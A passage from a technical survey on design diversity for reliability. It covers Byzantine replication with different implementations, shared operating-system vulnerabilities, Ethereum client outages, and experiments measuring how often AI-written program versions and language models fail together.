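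A second channel that can act alone also adds false alarms, which can be dangerous in flight. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that an aircraft monitor with a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect would substantially reduce missed failures. Where a false alarm would be dangerous, the chance that the monitor's imperfections could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

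## Byzantine replication with different implementations

Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols guarantee correct answers only while at most f of their 3f + 1 replicas are faulty. The protocols can't enforce this limit, so operators have to choose replicas that are unlikely to fail together.

### What the fault threshold assumes

*BASE* (Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov, 2003) describes BFT, a protocol in which one replica, the primary, numbers each request. The other replicas check the numbers and replace the primary if it seems to have failed. All the replicas execute the request and reply, and the client accepts a result once f + 1 of them have sent it. If no more than f replicas are faulty, at least one of those f + 1 must be correct. But if a bug makes f + 1 replicas (two in a system of four) compute the same wrong result, the client can accept it.

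*PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) reports that most current deployments run the same code on every replica, so one bug can make them all faulty. Protocol code is complicated enough to contain serious mistakes. The paper describes one in Themis, a BFT implementation that did not properly check who had sent a message. A single faulty replica could therefore impersonate others and vote several times, which would remove the protection that counting votes provides.

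Attackers make the assumption of independent failures harder to defend. Most measures of dependence average over the inputs that a system meets in normal use, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose two versions each fail on one random input in a thousand and fail together on only one in a billion, a thousandth of the rate that independence predicts. An attacker who finds one of the shared inputs can send it and be certain that both versions will fail. Security therefore depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

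Even replicas that share no weaknesses give less protection against attackers than against accidents. Two rare accidents seldom happen together, but an attacker who has taken over one replica can hold it while looking for a way into the next. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) describes such an attack on a fully patched system. If the replicas are identical, the attacker spends most of the time finding one unknown vulnerability, then repeats the attack on f more replicas with little extra effort. If the replicas share no vulnerabilities, the attacker needs f + 1 separate ones. Finding them takes longer, and a vendor may fix one before the attacker finds the last.

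### At most f replicas for each implementation

Suppose a bug in an implementation makes every replica that runs it faulty. The protocol's guarantee then holds only if that implementation runs on at most f replicas. Under this limit, three implementations can cover at most 3f of the 3f + 1 replicas the protocol needs, so the system needs at least four implementations, whatever f is. A system that has to tolerate only crashes needs 2f + 1 replicas, and the same reasoning gives a minimum of three implementations.

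With f = 10, for example, the operator could divide 31 replicas among four implementations as 10, 10, 10 and 1, or as 8, 8, 8 and 7. The more even division is safer because the system can lose two more replicas for unrelated reasons after a bug disables eight, but none after a bug disables ten. With f = 1, any bug that disables a replica leaves no margin, so the system cannot also tolerate a broken disk in another.

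A system needs many more implementations to survive bugs in several of them at once. If there are m implementations, the k most widely used ones run on at least k/m of the replicas. That share has to stay below a third, so m must be at least 3k + 1. The system therefore needs at least seven implementations to survive simultaneous bugs in two of them, and at least ten to survive bugs in three.

Four implementations also do little to slow an attacker in a large system. The two most widely used ones together cover at least half the replicas, so two exploits are always enough:

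| f | Replicas | Exploits needed: one implementation | Exploits needed: four, each on at most f replicas | Exploits needed: all replicas different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The limit of f applies to everything that replicas can share. Four different protocol programs that call the same cryptographic library count as one implementation if the bug is in the library. Vogel and colleagues add that replicas in one region or under one operator can fail together.

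Writing four complete implementations is expensive. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) estimates the expense by splitting replicas into small parts that each do one task and counting the parts that would need different implementations. For f = 1, an ordinary system that tolerates only crashes has 24 parts. Diversifying a full Byzantine system involves 46 parts, or 192 per cent of that baseline. The paper also describes a design with an outer shell of seven parts. Diversifying only the shell would reduce the figure to 29 per cent, but a fault in the undiversified core could still affect every replica.

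### Reusing existing programs

Competing products are a cheaper source of versions. Baudry and Monperrus call this natural diversity, because the market produces it without anyone planning it. BASE, which Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov first presented in 2001, lets each replica of a service run a different existing product. Databases, web servers, file systems and operating systems each already had four or more separately maintained implementations, enough to satisfy the rule. Vendors spread the cost of each one over all their customers, so the operator of a replicated system does not have to pay to develop four.

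BFT needs replicas that give the same results for the same sequence of requests, but existing products do not behave identically, even when they are all correct. Castro and colleagues worked with NFS, a standard for sharing files over a network. Two NFS servers can use different internal identifiers for the same file, give it slightly different timestamps and list the contents of a directory in a different order. A client that compared their replies directly would find many mismatches, even if both servers were working correctly.

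BASE solves this with an abstract state, a common description of the service that includes only what clients can observe. For the file service, the abstract state is an array of numbered slots, each holding a file, a directory, a link or nothing. A small program called a conformance wrapper surrounds each server and makes it follow the common description. Wrapper designers can treat the server as a black box.

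The wrapper builds a file's identifier from its slot number and a counter that increases each time the slot is assigned to a new file. Because all the replicas assign slots by the same rule, they produce the same identifier. Each wrapper keeps a table that maps this identifier to the one its own server uses.

The protocol puts the requests in a single sequence, and the wrapper passes those that change data to the server one at a time, so the server cannot reorder them. When a client asks for a directory's contents, the wrapper sorts the names alphabetically before replying, so all replicas list them in the same order.

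Timestamps are harder to handle because the replicas must agree on a value that none of them can calculate from the request. The primary proposes a time, and the other replicas check that it is close to their own clocks and later than the previous one. Without this check, a faulty primary could propose the same time for every change to a file. Clients use the time of the last change to decide whether their saved copy is out of date, so they would keep using old data.

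Even error messages can differ between replicas, since one replica's disk may fill up before another's. The abstract state therefore includes a total capacity, which the designers set low enough to fit on every replica's disk, so all the replicas report a full disk at the same point.

Each wrapper can also convert its server's data into the abstract state and back, so a replica that has missed requests or has corrupted files can copy the correct contents from replicas that run other operating systems.

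Castro and colleagues measured the cost with a benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files:

| System | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Linux server, no replication | 338 |
| FreeBSD server, no replication | 848 |
| Solaris server, no replication | 1,009 |
| OpenBSD server, no replication | 1,599 |
| BASE with four Linux replicas | 428 |
| BASE with one replica of each system | 1,662 |

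With four identical replicas, the service took 26 per cent longer than a single Linux server. Castro and colleagues attribute about 15 percentage points of this to the Byzantine protocol and 11 to the wrappers and state conversion. With four different systems, it took nearly five times as long as Linux alone, but only 4 per cent longer than OpenBSD alone. BASE needs replies from only three of the four replicas, but the slowest one kept falling behind and fetching data from the others, which slowed them down. Linux had an advantage in the comparison because its server replied before it had safely stored the data, contrary to the NFS standard.

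The wrapper and conversion functions contained 1,105 semicolons, a measure of program length that ignores comments and blank lines, compared with 17,735 in the related file-system, network and disk code in Linux. In a second example, an object database called Thor, the new code contained 658 semicolons, and the replicated version ran 29 to 45 per cent slower than the original in the benchmark. Thor's four replicas ran the same program, so the example tested how the system handled unpredictable behaviour, not whether it could combine different products. Thor's normal interface did not expose enough of its state, so the conversion functions had to use internal interfaces that a customer would not usually have. Products that behave very differently would need long wrappers, with more room for new bugs.

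These experiments measured speed and code size, not how often the four file servers failed on the same input. Castro and colleagues argued that competition would keep vendors' products independent, but separate companies can make the same mistake as easily as separate teams of students. All four file servers also use the same BASE wrapper and replication library, so a fault in either could make every replica fail.

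### Vulnerabilities that operating systems share

To see how often different products have the same weakness, Garcia and colleagues turned to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that lists the products each security flaw affects. They took 2,270 usable entries from 1994 to 2011 for 11 server operating systems and counted the flaws that affected more than one system. They did this for a server with all its usual software and for a stripped-down one, with no bundled applications, that an attacker can reach only through the network. Here are some of the pairs:

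| Operating systems | Shared flaws, all software | Shared flaws, stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and Solaris | 13 | 6 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 2 | 0 |

Systems with common ancestors share many flaws because they share code, while unrelated systems share few. For stripped-down servers, 18 of the 55 possible pairs had no recorded flaw in common. Of the shared flaws, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more.

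The most widespread of these flaws affected six systems and let an attacker block service by abusing TCP, the protocol most internet connections use. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a problem in the design of TCP. Programmers who wrote a new version from the same standard could therefore have reproduced it.

The 2011 study also tested whether past flaw records help in choosing future systems. Garcia and colleagues selected sets of four using data up to 2005, then counted the shared flaws reported from 2006 to 2010. Four replicas of Debian, the system with the fewest flaws in the earlier period, would have faced nine. A set of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD would have faced one, which affected Windows 2003 and OpenBSD. But four replicas tolerate only one fault, so an attacker able to exploit that flaw on both systems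 would still have exceeded the threshold.

There are too few operating systems to give every replica in a large group a different one. Tolerating four faults, for example, would require 13. Garcia and colleagues suggest counting different releases of one system as separate versions, since programmers replace some of the code between releases. Among 136 pairs of Debian and Red Hat releases, 85 per cent had no recorded flaw in common. However, older releases may be difficult to run on current hardware.

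The main objection to all these counts is that the database is incomplete. If someone reports a flaw in one system and nobody checks the others, a shared flaw looks unshared, and the systems appear more different than they are. Researchers also examine popular products more closely than obscure ones, so a count of zero may only mean that nobody has looked.

Garcia and colleagues also had to leave out 293 entries, mostly because the descriptions did not explain the flaw. Of these, 188 concerned Solaris, which is one of the four systems in the set that their selection methods produced most often. Nobody knows how many of those flaws other systems shared.

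The data can also overstate the risk of shared failures, because a report may list a system that nobody has confirmed to be vulnerable, and a shared flaw may need a different exploit on each system. Garcia and colleagues conclude that they cannot be certain whether their estimates are too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, their 2011 study listed nine systems for the TCP flaw, but their 2013 study listed six.

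Evidence from other sources is mixed. Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Rajnovic of 2,356 security warnings, 21 per cent of which affected more than one vendor, but they point out that it covered all kinds of software, including programs of little importance to servers. They also cite research on four database products in which only a few bugs affected more than one product and none made more than two fail. That research is stronger evidence in one respect, because ordinary bug reports, unlike vulnerability entries, usually include a script that reproduces the failure, so a researcher can more easily test whether another product has the same flaw.

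### Replacing, restarting and randomising replicas

New vulnerability reports can show that a set of operating systems is less safe than it seemed. Lazarus, a system from 2019, responds to such reports automatically. According to Vogel and colleagues, it monitors vulnerability databases, takes vulnerable replicas out of service, and installs the available patches before letting them return. Replacing a vulnerable replica with one that runs different software can keep the number of active replicas constant while the first is being patched.

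Lazarus can react only to published vulnerabilities, so it does not stop an attack that uses an unknown one. It can still help against an attacker who needs f + 1 exploits at the same time, because the attacker loses any exploit that is published. The method depends on the same incomplete databases as the operating-system studies. The component that orders replacements needs strong protection, since anyone who controlled it could choose the software of every replica.

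In periodic recovery, BASE restarts its replicas in turn, even if they show no sign of trouble, and each one then checks its data against the abstract state held by the others. An attacker who has taken over a replica loses it at the next restart. Without recovery, the system fails once more than f replicas have become faulty over its lifetime, but with recovery it fails only if more than f become faulty within one cycle of restarts, a period called the window of vulnerability.

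In the file-system benchmark, Castro and colleagues restarted one of four Linux replicas every 80 seconds, which gave a window of about six minutes. The service took 32 per cent longer than a single Linux server, or 26 per cent longer without restarts. With five times as much data, they restarted a replica every 250 seconds, and the window grew to about 17 minutes. The slowest recovery in that test took nearly three minutes, most of it spent reading and checking files. Services with much more data would need a faster way to check it.

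Restarting a replica with the same code removes the intruder but leaves the vulnerability, so the same exploit works again. If all the replicas have the flaw, the attacker may need only seconds to take over more than f of them. Recovery is therefore much more useful when replicas differ.

Automatic randomisation can make replicas somewhat different without any new programming. In proactive obfuscation, a method by Roeder and Schneider that Garcia and colleagues describe, each replica restarts with a newly generated program that does the same job but arranges its memory differently and may use different system call numbers. Many exploits take control of a program by overwriting a particular place in memory, so if the layout has changed, the attack will probably crash the program instead. Roeder and Schneider built a firewall and a storage service that work this way.

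A crash is better than a takeover, but an attacker who can crash more than f replicas with the same message still stops the service. Randomisation also preserves the program's behaviour, including its logic errors, so every randomised copy of Themis would still lack the sender check. Vogel and colleagues therefore say that these techniques can hide vulnerabilities but cannot remove them.

### Ethereum's clients

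The Ethereum blockchain is one of the few widely used systems with several separately written implementations of its protocol. Participants called validators deposit ether, the network's currency, as a stake and vote on blocks of transactions. Each vote is weighted by the validator's stake. A block can become final, meaning the network will not reverse it, when validators with two thirds of the total stake vote for it.

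A validator relies on two programs. An execution client processes the transactions and a consensus client handles the voting. Different teams write clients of each kind from a common specification. The effect of a fault in one client depends on how much of the stake relies on it:

| Share of stake on the faulty client | If the client stops working | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | Other clients keep making blocks final | Other clients make the correct chain final |
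| Between one third and two thirds | No block becomes final | Neither chain becomes final |
| More than two thirds | No block becomes final | The invalid chain can become final |

The limit of f replicas per implementation becomes a limit of just under a third of the stake per client, which again requires at least four clients. The designer of a replicated server can assign its software, but validators choose their own. Most have good reason to pick a popular client that many others have tested, even though this makes the network more fragile. The network also cannot check which client a validator runs, so published client shares are estimates. Vogel and colleagues cite a proposal to reward validators for diversity and to use secure hardware to verify which clients they run.

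A fault in Prysm, a consensus client, tested these limits on 4 December 2025. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* dates the network's Fusaka upgrade to the day before. Prysm nodes began receiving votes that referred to a block from an earlier period, apparently sent by computers that were out of sync with the network. To check such a vote, Prysm recalculated an old state of the blockchain. These recalculations used so much computing capacity that the nodes could not respond to their validators in time.

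*Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that nearly all Prysm nodes had the problem. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, or 18.5 per cent, and the share of validators voting fell as low as 75 per cent. More than four fifths of the blocks arrived in the 41 epochs, or 32-block periods, that some news reports described as missed. Patrick's *What broke Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade?* reports that validators lost about 382 ether in rewards.

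Blocks kept becoming final because the other clients had more than two thirds of the stake. Since Ethereum chooses who proposes each block roughly in proportion to stake, the missed blocks and votes suggest that Prysm had about a fifth to a quarter of the stake at the time. If another 9 per cent of the stake had relied on Prysm, less than two thirds of the stake would have voted and blocks would have stopped becoming final.

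Testing had not caught the fault. BeInCrypto's *Ethereum validators lost over 1 million to Prysm bug* reports that the developers had put the faulty code on test networks about a month earlier, where it caused no such outage. To end the outage, operators only had to restart Prysm with a different setting, as *Post Fusaka issues summary* explains, and the network began to recover soon after developers identified the cause.

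### Mistakes that several clients shared

Running different clients helped far less on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks, on 24 February 2025. Developers had just activated an upgrade called Pectra, which required execution clients to recognise new deposits by reading the records of the deposit contract, a program on the blockchain with a different address on each network. Three of the five execution-client teams had not set the right address for Holesky, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*.

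Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth correctly rejected, and the Holesky network split in two. A large majority of validators ran the three faulty clients, so the correct clients were outvoted. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that developers found the cause within an hour, but the network then went a long time without finalizing blocks.

ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* summarises an analysis by Besu's developers, who found that the common specification for the new deposit rules gave only the main network's address. Erigon and Reth still got the Holesky address right. The omission made the same error likely in several clients but not inevitable, much like a hard input in the Eckhardt-Lee model.

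Some of the faulty clients used an all-zero address and others used the main network's address, as EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* explains. A client that looks in either place on Holesky misses the real deposits, so different wrong settings can produce the same wrong result. The main network was not exposed to this omission because the specification included its address.

Correcting the setting did not immediately bring the validators back onto the same chain. Ethereum takes part of a validator's stake if it signs conflicting votes, a penalty called slashing. Validators therefore keep a record of their past votes and refuse to sign anything that conflicts with it. Those that had voted for the invalid chain could not always vote safely for the correct one. The summary in EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) told operators to leave this protection on, because slashings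 were making the network less stable. An update on 28 February told them to remove it so that their validators could rejoin. Stake lost on a test network has no real value, but the same choice could be very expensive on the main network.

A second failure followed on 5 March, when Pectra went live on another test network, Sepolia. Its deposit contract accepts deposits only from holders of a special token, so each deposit also produces a record of a token transfer. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (Van der Wijden, 2025) explains that the Geth client expected a 576-byte deposit record, found a 32-byte transfer record, and reported an error. Many blocks then contained no transactions.

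Beiko (2025) reports in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* that several execution clients had the same problem. Validators restored normal service about six and a half hours after the upgrade. Beiko adds that the problem could not have occurred on the main network, whose deposit contract has no such token. The teams had filled a gap in the specification wrongly on Holesky, while on Sepolia their clients shared an assumption about the contract's records that did not hold there.

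Besu's developers recommended that all clients use standard configuration files and fail to start if a value is missing, instead of falling back on a default. A client's developers can see a failed start and fix the cause before an upgrade, whereas a client with a wrong default keeps voting.

Comparing clients can also reveal mistakes before they do harm. On 27 February, while developers were still repairing Holesky, a participant in a security competition reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a new cryptographic function. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) describes the report's three test cases. Nethermind passed all three and Geth passed only one, which confirmed within hours that the fault was in Geth. A similar comparison could have exposed the wrong deposit address if it had included a deposit on Holesky and either Erigon or Reth, but comparing only Geth,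 Nethermind and Besu could have shown no differences.

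## Program versions written by AI

Coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct programs, have removed most of the cost that long limited N-version programming. In one project, language models produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. Thomas (2026) responded to news of the project in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Programmers who learned in similar ways make the same oversights, and different models may also share weaknesses, so Thomas hoped for more research before anyone called the method adequate for safety applications.

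### The launch interceptor task again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with agents instead of students. They kept the specification word for word and used the same kind of acceptance test, the same final run of a million inputs and the same definition of failure. The correct answers came from a new reference program, which they checked with 82 separate tests.

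The researchers used five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked each combination of tool and model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test, 12 produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave wrong answers. The Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to correct a rejected program.

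In the final run, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The average version failed 387 times in a million, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 experiment, so this comparison does not show that agents program better than people.

The versions did not fail independently (z = 29.20), and the excess of coincident failures was proportionally much larger within each language:

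| Versions | Number | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

The number 419 appears three times because the same mistake occurred in all three languages. It mainly affected two launch conditions that depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many versions computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

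The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. In a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, a correct program finds that the points fit, while a faulty program that uses the circumcircle finds that they don't.

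Other faults affected fewer versions. One program measured the distance to a line segment where the specification called for an infinite line, and others did not check whether a condition applied. The 11 Codex-written versions that passed the acceptance test had no failures.

### What voting gained

The researchers formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions. On average, a trio produced a wrong majority on 130.99 inputs, compared with 387.44 failures for a single version, and 11,844 trios never failed. The researchers describe this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and as support for Hatton's argument that voting can be worthwhile even when versions do not fail independently.

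The gain is a factor of three, much smaller than the factor of 19 that voting achieved with the students' programs. It also depends heavily on one version, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the failures. Without that version, the average number of failures per version drops to about 173.

The published totals fit together if 18 of the 21 versions that ever failed, including the worst one, all fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others both fail on another ten. This pattern, which the paper does not calculate, reproduces the 429 coincident failures, the 121 pairs of versions with identical failures, and the trios' average to two decimal places. If it holds, 5,406 of the 5,452 trios that failed contain at least two of the 18.

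| | One version | Vote of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 versions | 387 | 131 | 3.0 |
| Without the worst version | 173 | 123 | 1.4 |
| All 48, if failures were independent | 387 | 0.3 | about 1,250 |

In 1984, four students compared cosines instead of angles, but only eight inputs made more than one of their programs fail. Here, 16 AI-written versions would have the same 419 failures and no others, so for voting they are equivalent to copies of one program.

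In the Eckhardt-Lee model, these 419 inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, because 18 of the 48 versions fail on them. A vote among three versions is wrong on these inputs 31 per cent of the time, and a vote among five 27 per cent, so adding two versions would lower the average only from 131 failures to about 111. The other 30 versions handle these inputs correctly, so a vote among all 48 would have been right on all million inputs.

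A trio does protect against a very bad version, since no trio failed on more than 419 inputs. Better testing would provide much of the same protection. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has a 13 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. About 11,000 tests would give a 99 per cent chance of exposing the circle mistake. Such testing requires correct answers to compare against, which the researchers had from a reference program but a company writing new software usually would not.

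### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They took 224 problems from programming contests, leaving out those that models nearly always or hardly ever solved. Each of twelve models wrote five programs for every combination of problem, programming language and kind of prompt. With five languages and three kinds of prompt, this produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41 per cent that failed any of three basic tests.

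On ordinary inputs, an average of 66 per cent of the pairs of faulty programs for each problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 72 per cent.

To measure the value of voting, Nogueira and colleagues counted a group of versions as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They then divided this gain by the gain that independent failures would have given. A score of 1 means that voting achieved all of it, and a score of 0 means that voting achieved nothing. Overall, three versions scored 0.43 and five scored 0.44. The scores varied with what the versions in a group had in common:

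| Versions in the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even when the change was to request an unconventional solution. Each of the twelve models scored higher when mixed with other models than with more copies of itself. The best combination, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.69 with five versions.

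No mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and the strongest mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A developer who knows which model is best would do better to use it alone, at least on problems like these.

The scores are low partly because the independent calculation they are compared with treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. The Eckhardt-Lee model gives good reason to doubt this, so even perfectly isolated programmers would score below 1. Still, when the same score is calculated from failures per input, the students' 1984 programs score about 0.95 and the coding agents' versions of the same task about 0.66. The comparison with the 224 problems is rough, because in those problems a group gets no credit if it corrects only nine out of ten failing tests.

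Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though the 34 failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid without checking its layout. In another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they repeated a step that a direct formula could replace. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models never made this mistake.

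### Pairs of human and AI programs

If models tend to make the same mistakes, pairing an AI program with one written by a person might work better than pairing two AI programs. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using three problems from the Online Judge, the competition website that van der Meulen had used. The site's human-written programs predate language models. For each problem, the researchers asked 14 models for a total of 24,800 programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

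They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. To compare human and AI programs of equal quality, they removed the least reliable programs from each pool until the averages matched. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program:

| Problem | Average failure probability | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
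| 3n + 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pair did best in both cases. For some pools in the first problem, mixed pairs failed less often than independence predicts. Neither all-human nor all-AI pairs were consistently better than the other. In the third problem, two human programs had a gain of 2,093 and two AI programs 1,206, both at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

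Pairs that combine a human program with an AI program do well because the two kinds tend to fail on different inputs. In the 3n + 1 problem, a program receives two whole numbers and searches the range between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43 per cent of human programs failed, compared with about 2.5 per cent of programs from commercial models. The tests combine every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the first is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of them. This suggests that many of the human programs probably counted upwards from the first number and could not handle a range given in reverse.

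The same number of tests were hard for the smaller open models, which the researchers ran themselves. Commercial models may have learned about the trap from solutions and discussions that have long been online. On the third problem, the human programs did better than the commercial models' programs. More than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed 98 of the 99 tests, possibly because they did not print the answer in the required format. Most human programs did print it correctly.

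The largest gains in this study are weak evidence about dependence. When the average failure probability is one in ten million on 5,000 tests, at most one program in 2,000 can have any failure, so nearly every pair contains a perfect program. At that level, two AI programs for the 3n + 1 problem had a gain of about 11,500. The pool contained 11,503 perfect AI programs, and the formula gives a gain equal to the size of the pool when a pair fails only if it consists of the same faulty program twice. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can inflate such figures.

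The same caution applies to their results on programming languages. For the 3n + 1 problem, pairing AI programs in C++ and Java gave a gain of more than 44,000 at a failure probability of 1 in 20,000, more than twice what independence predicts. The corresponding human pairs gave a gain of 193. In the launch interceptor experiment, 55 per cent of the pairs of faulty versions in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63 per cent of those in the same language. Changing the coding tool had a similarly small effect, lowering the share from 65 to 55 per cent. The 224-problem study covers far more tasks than either of these, so its ranking of models ahead of languages is the better guide for now.

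Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased the gain from pairing two AI-written programs on two of the three problems. It also left fewer usable programs and made no difference to the gain from pairs that included a human-written program.

### Training data or specification

Models from different companies learn from overlapping code, and all the versions for a given task in these experiments were written from the same specification. Either could cause shared faults. The abstract of *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* attributes many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the paper's detailed analysis describes most of the faults as ordinary implementation mistakes. The circle condition is unambiguous, since three points either fit inside a circle or they don't, and 30 versions handled it correctly.

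A condition on angles is a better example of ambiguity. A program can compare the angle inside a corner with slightly less than 180 degrees, or the angle outside it with slightly more. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the prescribed comparison function ignores small differences, so some Gemini versions failed in borderline cases.

Vague task descriptions can make versions agree on a wrong answer. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked three models to write each of several hundred short programs ten times. One task was to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. In one widely used collection, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests on 10 to 16 per cent of tasks.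 When the descriptions were made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the figure was between 23 and 55 per cent.

The models could not have avoided some of those failures, because nobody could recover a requirement that the researchers had deleted. A voter still cannot detect them, since ten copies agree. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements increase disagreement both within and between models, and recommends comparing programs to detect ambiguity. Richter and Papadakis also found more disagreement on average, but none on many individual tasks. Comparing programs is therefore a useful way to detect unclear descriptions, though agreement is only weak evidence that a description was clear.

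Writing specifications in a second language can expose an ambiguity that repeated attempts in one language miss. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example in which formal specifications of one task agreed strongly within each of two languages but differed between them on what the program should return when the second of two words is empty. The original description had left that case open.

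Training data may cause AI-written versions to share faults. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that models' bugs often match common human errors, which the training data contain. It also finds that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce distinct types of bug. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) likewise reports large differences between models and languages among 86,726 programs that crashed or would not compile. A system can easily detect these failures, however, and plausible wrong answers are a greater threat to voting.

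Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorised solutions explain their results, because memorisation should have made the strongest models' failures the most similar, and they were the least similar. This is evidence against copying whole answers, but weaker evidence against a misconception that models absorbed from thousands of human programs. Shared training data cannot be the only cause, because programs written by people failed on the same inputs long before language models existed. Ambiguity cannot be the only cause either, because the contest problems had precise descriptions with one correct behaviour. The task alone does not explain the difficulty, since people and commercial models struggled with different inputs in the 3n + 1 problem. None of these experiments varied the training data while keeping the task fixed, so how much each cause contributes remains unknown.

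Shared mistakes mislead developers who choose among programs by similarity. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled the output of ten fairly small models. With perfect selection, the pool would have solved up to 83 per cent more problems than the best single model. Selecting the programs that most resembled the others worked badly, because the models often wrote similar wrong programs. Selecting a few dissimilar programs achieved up to 95 per cent of what perfect selection would have, but this method needs a test to identify the correct one, as a recovery block does.

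### Variants with proven equivalence

In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) use language models to create diverseversions of a program without relying on the models to interpret a specification. Their tool has a model rewrite an existing C function in several ways, in C or Go. It discards variants that do not compile or that fail the project's tests. A separate program then tries to prove that each remaining variant behaves the same as the original on every input, and the tool keeps only the variants for which the proof succeeds.

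The tool produced 234 proven variants of 30 functions in cryptography and multimedia software. Compilers often turn different source code into the same machine code, but 126 of the variants were still distinct after compilation. The finished program runs several variants together and stops if their results differ.

Using several AI-written variants of a function, each proved equivalent to the original, protects against compiler faults, much as using three compilers does on the Boeing 777. In July 2024 the Clang compiler had 340 unresolved reports of bugs that silently produce wrong machine code, one of which made a short program print −1 instead of −3. Such a bug often depends on the exact wording of the source code, so it is unlikely to affect every variant. However, the variants all share any fault in the original function, because a variant that behaved differently would fail the proof.

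## Shared errors among language models

In the coding experiments, voting helped more when the programs came from different models, but the gain was still less than half of what independent failures would have given. Companies that develop language models meet the conditions for independent development better than many N-version projects did, since they employ different people and keep much of their work secret from one another. But their models are trained on overlapping text and in similar ways. Whether models from different developers count as diverse versions therefore depends on how often they fail together, which researchers have measured mostly with exam questions.

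### Error agreement and the all-wrong rate

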